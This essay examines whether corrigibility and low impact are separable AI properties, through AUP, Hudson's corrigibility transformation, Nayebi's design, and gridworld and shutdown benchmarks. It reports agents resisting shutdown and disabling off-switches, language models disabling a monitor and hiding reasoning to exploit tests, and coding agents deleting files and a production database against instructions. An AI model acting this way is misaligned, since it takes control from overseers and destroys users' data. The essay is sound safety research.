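| Stepwise | Pulls the plug | 0 | 20 |
| Stepwise | Orders it to switch itself off | 20 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot compares the present with the moment of its deployment, when it was running. Being switched off is a large change by this measure, while guarding the plug keeps everything as it was. The underlying problem, which Krakovna and colleagues identify in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), is that this baseline also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, adds that the agent has an incentive to force its environment back to the initial state, which can mean interfering with other agents.

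Turner and colleagues observed such interference in a gridworld where the version of AUP with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet moving toward a person. The same version disabled the off-switch in their Correction gridworld, but they attribute that to how it handles delayed effects, so the result isn't clear evidence for the mechanism in the first row.

With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, a far-sighted agent has a reason to leave the plug alone, as the full version of AUP did with the off-switch in Correction. The incentive reverses in the third row, where the robot has to shut itself down. Doing nothing would leave it running, so obeying is the large change that the agent is penalized for.

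Turner and colleagues report a result that works the same way. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. It is therefore penalized for losing its entire ability to achieve those goals, which makes the reward for finishing 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. A designer who kept raising λ to be safe could end up with a robot that does very little and won't switch itself off.

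An agent can therefore be low impact without being corrigible, and it doesn't have to be an unusual agent. It is harder to establish that an agent can be corrigible without being low impact, because imagining a corrigible paperclip maximizer doesn't show that anyone could specify its goal.

### How the corrigibility transformation works

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives a procedure that turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. A goal here is a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. Shutdown counts as one kind of goal update. The designers choose which update channels the agent must respect, and the agent can still resist others, such as a stranger's attempt to reprogram it.

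A corrigible goal is defined by comparing the real world with one that is identical except that, in some set of future states, requests through the update channel no longer change the agent's goal. A goal is corrigible if the best actions by that goal are the same in both worlds, whichever set of states we pick.

An ordinary paperclip maximizer fails this test because it spends resources to block the channel in the real world but would not in the altered world. An agent that seeks out updates because it would benefit from a new goal also fails. The definition does not include the size of an action's effects.

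The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse updates at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any update and one that accepts it. Hudson's post compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.
2. For each action a, estimate Q(a, refuse), the total discounted reward by the original goal if the agent took that action, refused updates, and went on pursuing the original goal.
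3. Make that estimate the reward for choosing the action, *whether or not the agent refuses*. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent ignores all later rewards.
4. Add a bonus δ, which can be any positive number, for choosing the version that accepts updates.
5. Pay the reward after the agent has chosen its action but before it carries the action out.

The new reward is

R_C(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)

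R_C(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

In the lay summary of *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson describes this as rewarding each action for how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected updates.

An agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to block the channel. Steps 3 and 4 then remove its reason to refuse, by giving it the credit it would have received for refusing, plus a little extra for not refusing. It gets this bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it has no incentive to provoke one. A reward for actually being shut down would depend on the shutdown happening, so the agent's best policy could be to keep going back until somebody shut it down.

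Step 5 is meant to stop the agent from tampering with its own goal or predictions. By the time it could tamper with them, it already has its reward, and it doesn't care about the next one. The agent knows that it could refuse and what will happen if it accepts, so it isn't being deceived.

### Flooding the valley with the channel open

For the agent that has to secure a town's water supply, flooding the valley is worth 100 by its original goal, and slowly pumping groundwater is worth 60. Blocking the update channel subtracts 2, so blocking it and then flooding the valley is worth 98.

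Before the transformation, the agent can't refuse an order that reaches it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its overseers will tell it to stop before it has achieved anything. Flooding with the channel open is then worth only 90, so the agent blocks the channel first.

After the transformation, with a bonus of 1, the rewards are:

| Action | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley | 100 | 101 |
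| Pump slowly | 60 | 61 |
| Block the channel, then flood | 98 | 99 |

The agent floods the valley and accepts updates while doing so. The 10% chance of an order no longer matters, because every number is calculated assuming a refusal. A bigger bonus wouldn't prevent the flooding either, because it would raise every entry in the right-hand column by the same amount and flooding would still score highest.

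To save the valley, the designers have to change the original goal. Suppose they subtract 50 for flooding. The penalized agent prefers to pump, but without the transformation it still protects itself. Pumping with the channel open is worth 54, after allowing for the 10% chance of an order to stop, and blocking the channel before pumping is worth 58. Whether to add the penalty and whether to apply the transformation are separate choices, which lead to four different agents:

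| | No impact penalty | Penalty of 50 for flooding |
|---|---|---|
| **Original goal** | Blocks the channel and floods (98) | Blocks the channel and pumps (58) |
| **Transformed goal** | Floods and accepts updates (101) | Pumps and accepts updates (61) |

The penalty in this example covers only damage to the valley. If blocking the channel also added more than 4 to the penalty, the agent with the original goal would leave the channel open and pump. The properties would still be distinct, but a single penalty would produce both.

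### Theorem 3.1 and its conditions

The paper's main theorem has two parts. First, for every *basic* goal, the transformation produces a corrigible goal. Second, if a further assumption called Condition 1 holds, an agent pursuing the transformed goal performs as well on the original goal, until someone requests an update, as an agent that pursues the original goal directly.

A basic goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, places no value on which goal the agent has. The theorem doesn't cover non-basic goals, such as *remaining* a paperclip maximizer.

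Condition 1 is that what happens in the world depends on the agent's actions and not on the goal behind them, apart from some allowance for the goal staying unchanged. It would fail if people could tell which agents were corrigible and treated them differently. Hudson expects this would usually help corrigible agents, because people would be more willing to cooperate with them.

The first part holds because the transformed agent maximizes only its immediate reward, so its best actions are those with the highest value of Q(a, refuse) plus the bonus. If the world is changed so that updates have no effect, Q(a, refuse) stays the same, because a refused update has no effect anyway. The best actions are therefore the same in both worlds, as the definition requires.

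Hudson's theorem is a constructive proof that corrigibility, as Hudson defines it, doesn't imply low impact. The original goal can be as destructive as we like, and making the agent corrigible doesn't make it any gentler. If an agent with the original goal would flood the valley, its corrigible version floods the same valley just as efficiently. Under Condition 1, Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal when it is certain to survive updates.

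The transformed agent also lets people interrupt an action that is under way. For example, the overseers could open the dam's gates when the valley is half full and save the upper half. This is useful, although Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop.

Someone who prefers the four criteria of 2015 might reply that Hudson's definition is too weak to settle the matter, because it only rules out actions that the agent takes in order to avoid updates. If blocking the channel has no downside for the agent, it is indifferent between blocking the channel and leaving it open, so Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The problem gets worse if blocking the channel also brings in something useful. Suppose the equipment that carries the overseers' orders contains parts worth 5 to the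 dam. Dismantling it and then flooding is worth 103, or 104 with the bonus, so the agent dismantles it. Its goal is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, since the agent wants the parts and would take them in either world. Hudson's method shares this weakness with the simple form of utility indifference that Carey examined.

This objection is a good reason not to rely on the transformation in practice, but it doesn't show that corrigibility and low impact are linked. In the original example, where the agent loses 2 by blocking the channel, the channel stays open and the overseers can use it at any time, but the valley still floods.

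The transformation also has to deal with new agents that the first agent creates. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf, and penalizes it for creating any that aren't corrigible. This assumes that the designers know which actions create such agents, and Hudson doesn't offer a full definition. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* suggests that the requirement may not belong to corrigibility. We don't want a corrigible AI to build an incorrigible one, just as we don't want it to start a nuclear war, and a general solution for reversible actions might cover both. The post calls safe exploration and reversibility "mostly orthogonal to corrigibility". "Mostly" seems right, since the AI can't be corrected if its actions leave nobody alive to send updates.

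The theorem doesn't contradict *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata in every environment of a certain kind. That proof assumes an agent that values future reward, and so can gain by staying switched on or by rewriting its reward. Hudson's transformed agent has a discount factor of zero, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

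### Experiments in gridworlds

Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile represents the designated update channel and the other an unauthorized one. Each tile has its own button that disables it. The agent should disable the unauthorized tile, leave the designated one alone, and accept a shutdown if it comes.

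Five kinds of agent took part: a standard reinforcement learner, two that received a small or large reward for accepting shutdown, one that had no ability to refuse, and one with the transformed goal. Hudson trained each kind 64 times from different random starting points. With both tiles active, the results were:

| Agent | Disabled the update channel | Refused a shutdown | Accepted a shutdown |
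|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% |
| Unable to refuse | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformed goal | 3.1% | 0% | 89.1% |

Since the signal came only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every shutdown. All of them reached the goal when both tiles were off, so they hadn't become timid. By contrast, making agents unable to refuse led most of them to disable the channel, as the water agent does before its transformation.

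The agents with a large reward are a weaker comparison. They would have earned 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal, so a well-trained agent would have accepted eagerly. These agents accepted 9.4% of the time, which suggests that they hadn't learned to choose the larger reward. Before the main training, Hudson had trained every agent on routes where it refused shutdown, and the large reward evidently didn't undo that. Part of the gap in the table may therefore reflect how easily each agent learns, rather than what it has an incentive to do.

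In the second gridworld, the agent earns a point for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe, but its designers want only ripe fruit. They watch some of the unripe fruit, and if the agent picks one of those, there is a 90% chance they try to replace its policy with one that picks only ripe fruit.

Standard agents refused the update about 95% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid fruit that people were watching, picking fewer than one per run, compared with about eight for the standard agents. The transformed agents didn't avoid watched fruit, and they accepted the update in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was. Before the update, they picked unripe fruit like any other agent with the original goal, so the transformation made them correctable but not any more careful.

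### An experiment with language models

The third experiment used three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) on 64 coding problems. The tests contradict the written instructions, so the only way to pass is to exploit them. The prompt told the models to exploit the tests, but also that a monitor, another language model, would read their reasoning and that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected the plan.

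Hudson compared three versions of the prompt. In the baseline version, the models had no option to disable the monitor. In another, they had the option and the goal of passing the tests without getting caught. The last version offered the same option but described the transformed goal in words: the model should act as though it would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

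| | No option to disable the monitor | Option to disable it | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

When the models had the option to disable the monitor, GLM-5-Turbo always took it, Kimi-K2.5 took it 87.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused, took it 32.8% of the time. With the transformed goal, Kimi-K2.5 disabled the monitor twice in 64 attempts and the others never did. Attempts to hide reasoning didn't help in any condition, because the monitor caught almost everything.

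The models exploited the tests roughly 90% of the time under all three prompts, but with the transformed goal their resistance to oversight fell from 73.4% to 1.0%. We would expect this if deference and good behavior were separate, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. That prompt told the models directly not to disable the monitor, so the drop may only mean that they follow instructions. Hudson didn't train any language model on a transformed goal, and suggests that doing so would make the behavior more robust. Exploiting a coding test is also very minor misbehavior. The experiment therefore separates deference from doing the task honestly, but for drastic actions we still have to rely on the theorem.

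### Corrigibility and net benefit

Aran Nayebi proves a similar-sounding result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Proposition 2 states that corrigibility and *net benefit* are logically independent, where an assistant is net-beneficial if the expected value of the outcome to the human is positive. The setting is a single round of the off-switch game in which neither player sees everything, and the proof consists of two examples.

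- **Corrigible but not beneficial.** The assistant's action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. The human approves whatever the assistant proposes. A fully corrigible assistant asks, tells the truth, gets permission, and brings about an outcome worth −2.
- **Beneficial but not corrigible.** The action is worth some small positive amount and shutting down is worth 0. The assistant says nothing, disables the off-switch and acts. The human is slightly better off.

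As in the original off-switch game, these payoffs measure how much the human values the outcome, so the proposition is about benefit, not impact. The −2 in the first example could stand for a small impact, such as a lost file, or a large one, such as a flooded valley.

The corrigible assistant in the proof also comes from Nayebi's own design, which gives low impact a separate term. It sends only minimum-impact messages, so it can't serve as an example of a corrigible agent with a large impact. A version without the low-impact term could. If it asked to flood a valley, the human, who approves everything, would agree, and the assistant would cause the flood.

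### Separable properties can still occur together

One corrigible agent with high impact and one low-impact agent that isn't corrigible are enough to show that the two properties are logically independent, but they don't show how common such combinations are among the agents that people actually build. Similarly, some tall people are light and some short people are heavy, but we should still expect someone who is two meters tall to weigh more than average.

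Hudson's theorem doesn't settle this either, because it applies to every basic goal, including goals with a strict impact penalty, and doesn't predict which one developers will choose. Developers who work to make a system corrigible may well want it to be careful too. In the discussion under *Simplifying Corrigibility*, one participant proposes adding low impact and reversibility to an AI that is already indifferent to changes in its goals, so that it doesn't manipulate people in the short term, but concedes that the tools for this don't exist yet.

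The overseers could also create a correlation between corrigibility and low impact. Most people would object to losing a valley, so an agent that listens to them will flood fewer valleys than one that doesn't, provided they hear about the plan in time. So someone can accept Hudson's theorem and still expect most corrigible agents to have a modest impact.

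## What is gained by specifying and testing the two separately?

Suppose the overseers discover that the agent's new dam has flooded the valley behind it. If their only standard is a broad definition of corrigibility that includes low impact, they can conclude that the agent wasn't corrigible, but they still don't know what to repair. With two definitions, they can check deference and impact separately. They find that the deference mechanism worked, because the agent left the update channel open and would have stopped on request. They also find that the agent's goal didn't account for the loss of the valley, so they need to add an impact penalty but don't need to change the update channel.

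Besides making failures easier to trace, separation could let designers relax the impact limit for one task without loosening deference, and could let researchers prove something about deference before anyone has a good measure of impact. But these last two advantages are useful only if the two parts still work when combined in one agent.

### Adding a penalty to the valley agent

Suppose the designers of the water agent change its original goal to subtract 50 for flooding and 5 for pumping, which slightly lowers the water table. They then apply Hudson's corrigibility transformation with a bonus of 1 for accepting updates.

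| Action | Task value | Minus penalty (refuse updates) | Plus bonus (accept updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 100 | 50 | 51 |
| Pump | 60 | 55 | **56** |
| Block the channel, then flood | 98 | 48 | 49 |
| Block the channel, then pump | 58 | 53 | 54 |

The agent pumps and accepts updates. In a severe drought, the designers might decide that supplying the town with water matters more than sparing the valley. If they multiply both penalties by a weight λ, flooding is worth 100 − 50λ and pumping 60 − 5λ, so the agent floods whenever λ is below about 0.89. It accepts updates at every value of λ, because the bonus for accepting is the same for every action.

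The order of the two steps can matter. Suppose the penalty also counts being switched off as an impact of 20, and there is a 10% chance of a shutdown order. If the designers include the penalty in the goal before the transformation, the 20 never enters the calculation, because the transformation values every action as if the agent refused updates. If they add the penalty afterwards, accepting updates brings an expected penalty of 2 and a bonus of only 1, so the agent refuses.

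Hudson recommends work on conservative agents, including AUP, as a complement to the transformation, partly because an agent can cut off the update channel as a side effect. The agent that dismantled the channel's equipment for its parts made a net gain of 3. An impact penalty of more than 3 for destroying equipment would remove that incentive, so a separate limit on impact can also prevent a failure that the deference mechanism does not.

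### Is an AUP-penalized goal "basic"?

Hudson's theorem covers only basic goals, which are goals that don't favor the agent having one goal over another. A fixed penalty for flooding meets this condition, since a flooded valley is equally bad whatever goal the agent has. It is less obvious that AUP does, because AUP penalizes changes in the agent's own abilities, and an agent that loses its goal might seem to lose the ability to achieve things.

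Turner and colleagues calculate Qᵢ using the auxiliary reward Rᵢ in place of the agent's actual goal, so the actual goal doesn't affect the result. If the auxiliary rewards concern only the outside world, and the world responds to the agent's actions rather than its goal, a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer in the same position receive the same penalty. The penalized goal is then basic, and the theorem applies.

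The condition fails if the designers instead calculate each Qᵢ from what the agent will actually do. Shutdown counts as a goal update, and an agent that has shut down collects nothing, so the penalty would depend on the agent's current goal.

It also fails if one of the auxiliary rewards is for keeping the same goal. The version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* published in February 2026 includes such a reward, worth 1 while the agent's values and their weights are unchanged and 0 otherwise. Nayebi adds it to discourage the agent from rewriting its own values or getting a human to rewrite them. This makes sense there, where the only correction is an off-switch. But if overseers also need to change the agent's goal, the same reward could discourage the agent from reporting a flaw that would lead them to change it.

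### Nayebi's five heads

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has the most detailed design for separating the two properties. Nayebi objects to methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which combine every norm into one learned score, because they don't guarantee that obeying the off-switch will outweigh doing the task. Nayebi instead proposes five separate utility functions, or "heads".

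The setting is the same single-round off-switch game that Nayebi uses to separate corrigibility from net benefit. The assistant has the usual three moves and can also send the human a message. The heads score the round as follows:

- **Deference.** U₁ is +1 if the assistant waits, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
- **Switch access.** U₂ = −|E∅[w] − E′[w]|, where w is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't.
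- **Truthfulness.** U₃ is +1 if every sentence in the message is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact.** U₄ = −(1/k) Σᵢ |E∅[uᵢ] − E′[uᵢ]|, where u₁ to u_k are auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1.
- **Task.** U₅ is the value to the human of the action if it goes ahead, or of the alternative if it doesn't. Both lie between −B and B.

E′ is an average over the assistant's beliefs about the next state. E∅ is what that average would have been if the assistant had done nothing for one step, which is the stepwise baseline. (An extended version of the paper uses the present state as the baseline instead.) U₄ is therefore a form of AUP for an agent that isn't sure what state the world is in.

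The assistant maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights are positive, each is smaller than the one before, and they satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅ (W1)

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅ (W2)

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) α₅ (W3)

For the proof to work, c_min has to be the nonzero value of U₄ closest to zero, which is the mildest penalty that any impact can incur. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 pass:

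| Condition | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 10 | 6 + 2.5 + 1 = 9.5 |
| W2 | 6 | 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 |
| W3 | 5 | (2 / 0.5) × 1 = 4 |

According to Theorem 1, an assistant that maximizes this sum always waits, leaves the switch working, tells only the truth, and has a U₄ of zero. Within those limits, it does as well as it can on the task.

The assistant waits because any policy that sometimes acts at once can be improved by waiting in those cases instead. Waiting gains 2 × 10 = 20 on deference. It loses at most 2 × 6 = 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, a total of 19. Waiting is therefore better by at least 1, whatever the human is like and whatever the human or the assistant knows.

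The only fact this argument uses about the low-impact head is that U₄ lies between −1 and 0. Researchers could replace AUP with a better impact measure on the same scale, and the proof that the assistant waits would still hold. This shows that some results about deference can be proved before anyone has a theory of impact.

An assistant that always waits needn't be less useful. In Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game, always asking earned an average of 1, while the best strategy earned 7/4 by sometimes bypassing the human. Nayebi's assistant can also truthfully tell the human which code it has. She can then block both harmful combinations, which raises the average to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, assuming the low-impact head doesn't interfere.

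### Low impact in the design but not in the definition

Nayebi also defines corrigibility for a game with many rounds. In every round before shutdown, a corrigible assistant meets four conditions:

1. It shuts down if either player chooses shutdown.
2. It doesn't disable, hide or press the off-switch, and doesn't increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing.
3. Any sub-agent it creates meets the first three conditions too.
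4. Otherwise, it maximizes the task utility.

The definition contains no general limit on impact, even though the design includes a head for limiting it. An agent could cause a flood and still satisfy all four conditions, as long as the overseers stayed fully in control. However, the second condition relies on a "control meter", and the designer decides how far each action moves it. Nayebi suggests that irreversible actions should move it quickly. A designer who applied this to every irreversible action, including causing a flood, would turn the second condition into a limit on impact.

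The single-round results separate the two properties less clearly. Nayebi counts a U₄ of zero as part of Soares and colleagues' third desideratum, even though that desideratum requires only that the agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown.

It is also unclear whether the low-impact head limits an action that the human has approved. In the proof, Nayebi describes the aim as preventing irreversible actions "that the human does not explicitly approve". If the assistant asks to flood the valley and the human agrees, we can score the round in two ways.

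U₄ is zero if it covers only the assistant's own move and message, because waiting and telling the truth change nothing. The low-impact head then has no effect, and the valley floods.

The formula suggests a different score, because E′ takes the human's reply into account. After a yes, the assistant expects a flooded valley. Suppose U₄ is then −0.5, the flood earns the maximum task score of 1, and a no scores zero on both heads. With the weights above, a yes scores −2.5 + 1 = −1.5, so the assistant does better if she says no. It still waits, but it has a reason to choose whichever true message is most likely to make her say no. If she approves everything, no message can bring U₄ to zero, which contradicts Theorem 1, so the theorem fits the narrower scoring better.

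Either way, the human gets the flood if they insist on it. The wider scoring would matter more in the game with many rounds, where the assistant also chooses what to propose and could suggest pumping instead.

### When the heads are learned

Real designers would have to train a model to estimate the heads, and the estimates would contain errors. Theorem 2 bounds the probability of failure, meaning that the assistant doesn't wait, tells a lie, or has a U₄ below zero:

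Pr(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

ε_model is the largest error in the learned total utility, and ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one. The Δs are safety margins:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 1
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 5
- Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 0.5

With these margins, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 times the combined error. Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% with perfect planning would require a learned utility accurate to within about 0.0008, on a scale where waiting instead of acting is worth 20.

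The theorem also assumes that this accuracy holds in every possible situation. The paper's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, which is a much weaker requirement. A learned head can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a rare case, such as the first time the assistant considers flooding a valley.

The proof gives a separate bound for each kind of failure, so a designer can see which part is weakest. Here, the bound is 1 times the combined error for failing to wait, 0.2 times for lying, and 2 times for impact. Raising the low-impact weight from 5 to 5.5 would reduce the bound for impact from 2 to about 1.3, but it would double the bound for failing to wait, because Δ₁ would fall to 0.5. To restore the original margin, the designer would also have to raise the deference weight by 0.25. The heads are defined separately but added into one sum, so a designer who changes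 one weight has to check the others. Hudson's transformation doesn't have this problem, since any positive bonus works with any penalty.

Very small impacts are also a problem. If c_min were −0.01, W3 would require the low-impact weight to be more than 200 times the task weight. The published version suggests rounding every penalty up to a multiple of a fixed step. A step of 0.5 brings the requirement back to 4 times, but then the assistant treats a trivial side effect as seriously as a moderate one.

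The bound for many rounds is much weaker. It requires every margin to exceed 2B_max × γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B_max is the sum of the weights after the task weight is multiplied by B. In the example, B_max is 30, so γ would have to be below about 0.008. An assistant with so low a γ would give almost no weight to anything beyond the current round. Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996 in their gridworlds.

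Choosing better weights doesn't help much. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for any γ below 0.2 when c_min is −0.5, but this limit looks too high. Δ₃ is less than half of α₄, and B_max is more than four times α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/17, or about 0.06. Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards for larger discount factors.

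The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.05, it contains a factor of 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 after three rounds. For now, the single-round theorem is more useful.

### Separate tests in gridworlds

Researchers tested the two properties separately long before Nayebi's design. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small environments, including one for "safe interruptibility" and another for side effects. In each, the agent sees a reward function, and the researchers score the agent with a hidden performance function that also covers the safety objective.

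The interruptibility test, which Hudson's first gridworld extends, checks whether an agent neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Performance is the agent's reward in episodes without an interruption. Leike and colleagues note that this measure is imperfect and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

In the side-effects test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same environments, reports a reward of 45 but a performance score of only 35 for pushing the box straight down, where the agent can't retrieve it. It reports 43 on both for a short detour that keeps the box movable, so an agent that maximizes only its reward does irreversible damage to gain 2 points.

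Turner and colleagues' results show why separate scores help. Averaging across their tests would have made the four impact-penalized agents that disabled the off-switch look fairly safe.

### Shutdown tests for language models

Recent evaluations of language-model agents mostly measure one property or the other. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when told to. They cut off a recording of an agent at work, inserted a shutdown request, and had a model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' real conversations with coding agents). With seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten cutoff points, they ran 63,000 tests.

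Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on anyway. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request, then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work.

When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. When they hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents read during a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, and Qwen stopped for none. A model can therefore look deferential because it stops for anyone, so a test of deference has to check whose instructions the model accepts.

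ShutdownMod tests only part of corrigibility. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. They cite experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. ShutdownMod also doesn't measure side effects, because it blocks any task commands the agent issues after the shutdown request.

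### Side-effect tests for language models

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unauthorized side effects in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the internal ticket. Each task has a list of changes the user has authorized. A program compares this list with what the agent did, and separately checks whether the agent achieved the goal.

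Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included at least one unauthorized change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal still included an unauthorized change, and those runs would have passed a test that measured only task success.

Counting unauthorized changes isn't quite the same as measuring impact. The benchmark doesn't measure how serious a change is, so it counts an unwanted comment on a ticket as a violation, but not the deletion of a year of meetings if the user asked for it. An impact penalty would normally penalize the deletion more. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) looks for more destructive effects by testing coding agents for "harmful success", in which the agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts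 data.

### Does any evaluation measure both?

None of these three benchmarks measures both shutdown and side effects. Two studies from 2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, come closer by putting language-model agents in the old gridworlds, including the off-switch and side-effects environments. The second study also includes text versions of the problems, set in realistic work such as database migration, and its agents aren't told the safety objectives. But the two properties still appear in different environments, so no agent faces a shutdown request and a risk of side effects at the same time.

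We can roughly compare the results of the two larger benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on both, so each of the other rows compares different models from the same family. We leave out the smaller GPT and Gemini models.

| Family | Unauthorized changes (*Task Success Is Not Enough*) | Failed to stop (Biyani and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25.9% (3.5 Plus) | 11.7% (3.8 27B) |
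| DeepSeek | 23.9% (V3.2) | 8.5% (V4 Pro) |
| Kimi | 18.9% (K2.5) | 3.9% (K3) |
| Claude | 13.4% (Opus 4.6), 12.4% (Sonnet 4.6) | 0.0% (Fable 5) |
| GPT | 7.5% (5.4) | 0.3% (5.6-Sol) |
| Gemini | 5.5% (3.1 Pro) | 1.1% (3.1 Pro) |

The three families that made the most unauthorized changes were also the three that most often failed to stop. This is weak evidence, since there were only six families and the versions were mismatched, but the two kinds of failure may share a cause, perhaps how well a model follows instructions in general. If so, one round of training might improve both scores, though developers would still need both tests to check.

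Separate tests can miss failures that occur only when the two properties interact. Suppose an agent is told to stop while it is halfway through moving a company's database. Stopping at once passes the shutdown test but may leave the data unusable, while finishing the move first protects the data but fails the test. A side-effect test without an interruption wouldn't reveal this problem. Biyani and colleagues' method works on recordings of any task, so someone could use it to insert shutdown requests into side-effect benchmarks. They could then let the agent's commands run in a sandbox and record both whether it stopped and the state it left behind.

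## What harm can a deferential agent still do?

An agent that stops whenever someone tells it to can pass a shutdown test and still do a lot of damage. The off-switch game leaves out most of the ways this can happen. In the game, the robot announces a plan and waits for an answer, the human knows what the plan is worth to her and decides well, and switching the robot off has no downside. When any of these assumptions fails, an agent can do harm without resisting anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant the game as a simple model of messier situations, and they left for future work the case where the human is unsure about the robot's plans.

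### When the stop order comes too late

Corrigibility in the narrow sense requires an agent to accept an order to stop, but not to ask before it starts. Suppose an agent tidying a large database follows a faulty rule and deletes 1,000 good records a minute. Someone takes ten minutes to notice, work out what is happening and send the order. The agent stops as soon as the order arrives, but by then it has deleted 10,000 good records.

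The loss is the rate of damage multiplied by the delay, so halving the delay would save 5,000 records. Making the agent more obedient would save none, because it already obeyed perfectly.

Real agents can work much faster than this. A developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026). An order to stop after one minute would have saved only about 20,000 of those files. The developer had told the agent to leave the working files alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was clearing out a test environment full of Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere, and it followed them to the live files. It broke the instruction by mistake rather than by refusing it. The story comes from a single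 Reddit post, since deleted, so we shouldn't put much weight on the details.

A working off-switch doesn't prevent harm if it is used too late. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary folders. The agent tested whether the script could ever delete his home directory, and the test correctly flagged the directory as dangerous. Then the test's own cleanup step, which reused the same variable name, deleted it. Guillemot stopped the process, but too late to save 700 GB of files. He later recovered most of the data from other sources.

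Hudson writes that corrigibility "is not a panacea", partly because an agent can do damage before anyone can request an update. Besides AUP, Hudson points to a paper by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter on pessimistic agents for making agents act more conservatively.

### Did the agent disobey?

When an agent destroys something, we can't say which property failed until we know whether it disobeyed an instruction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The project was also under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune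 (2025) reported.

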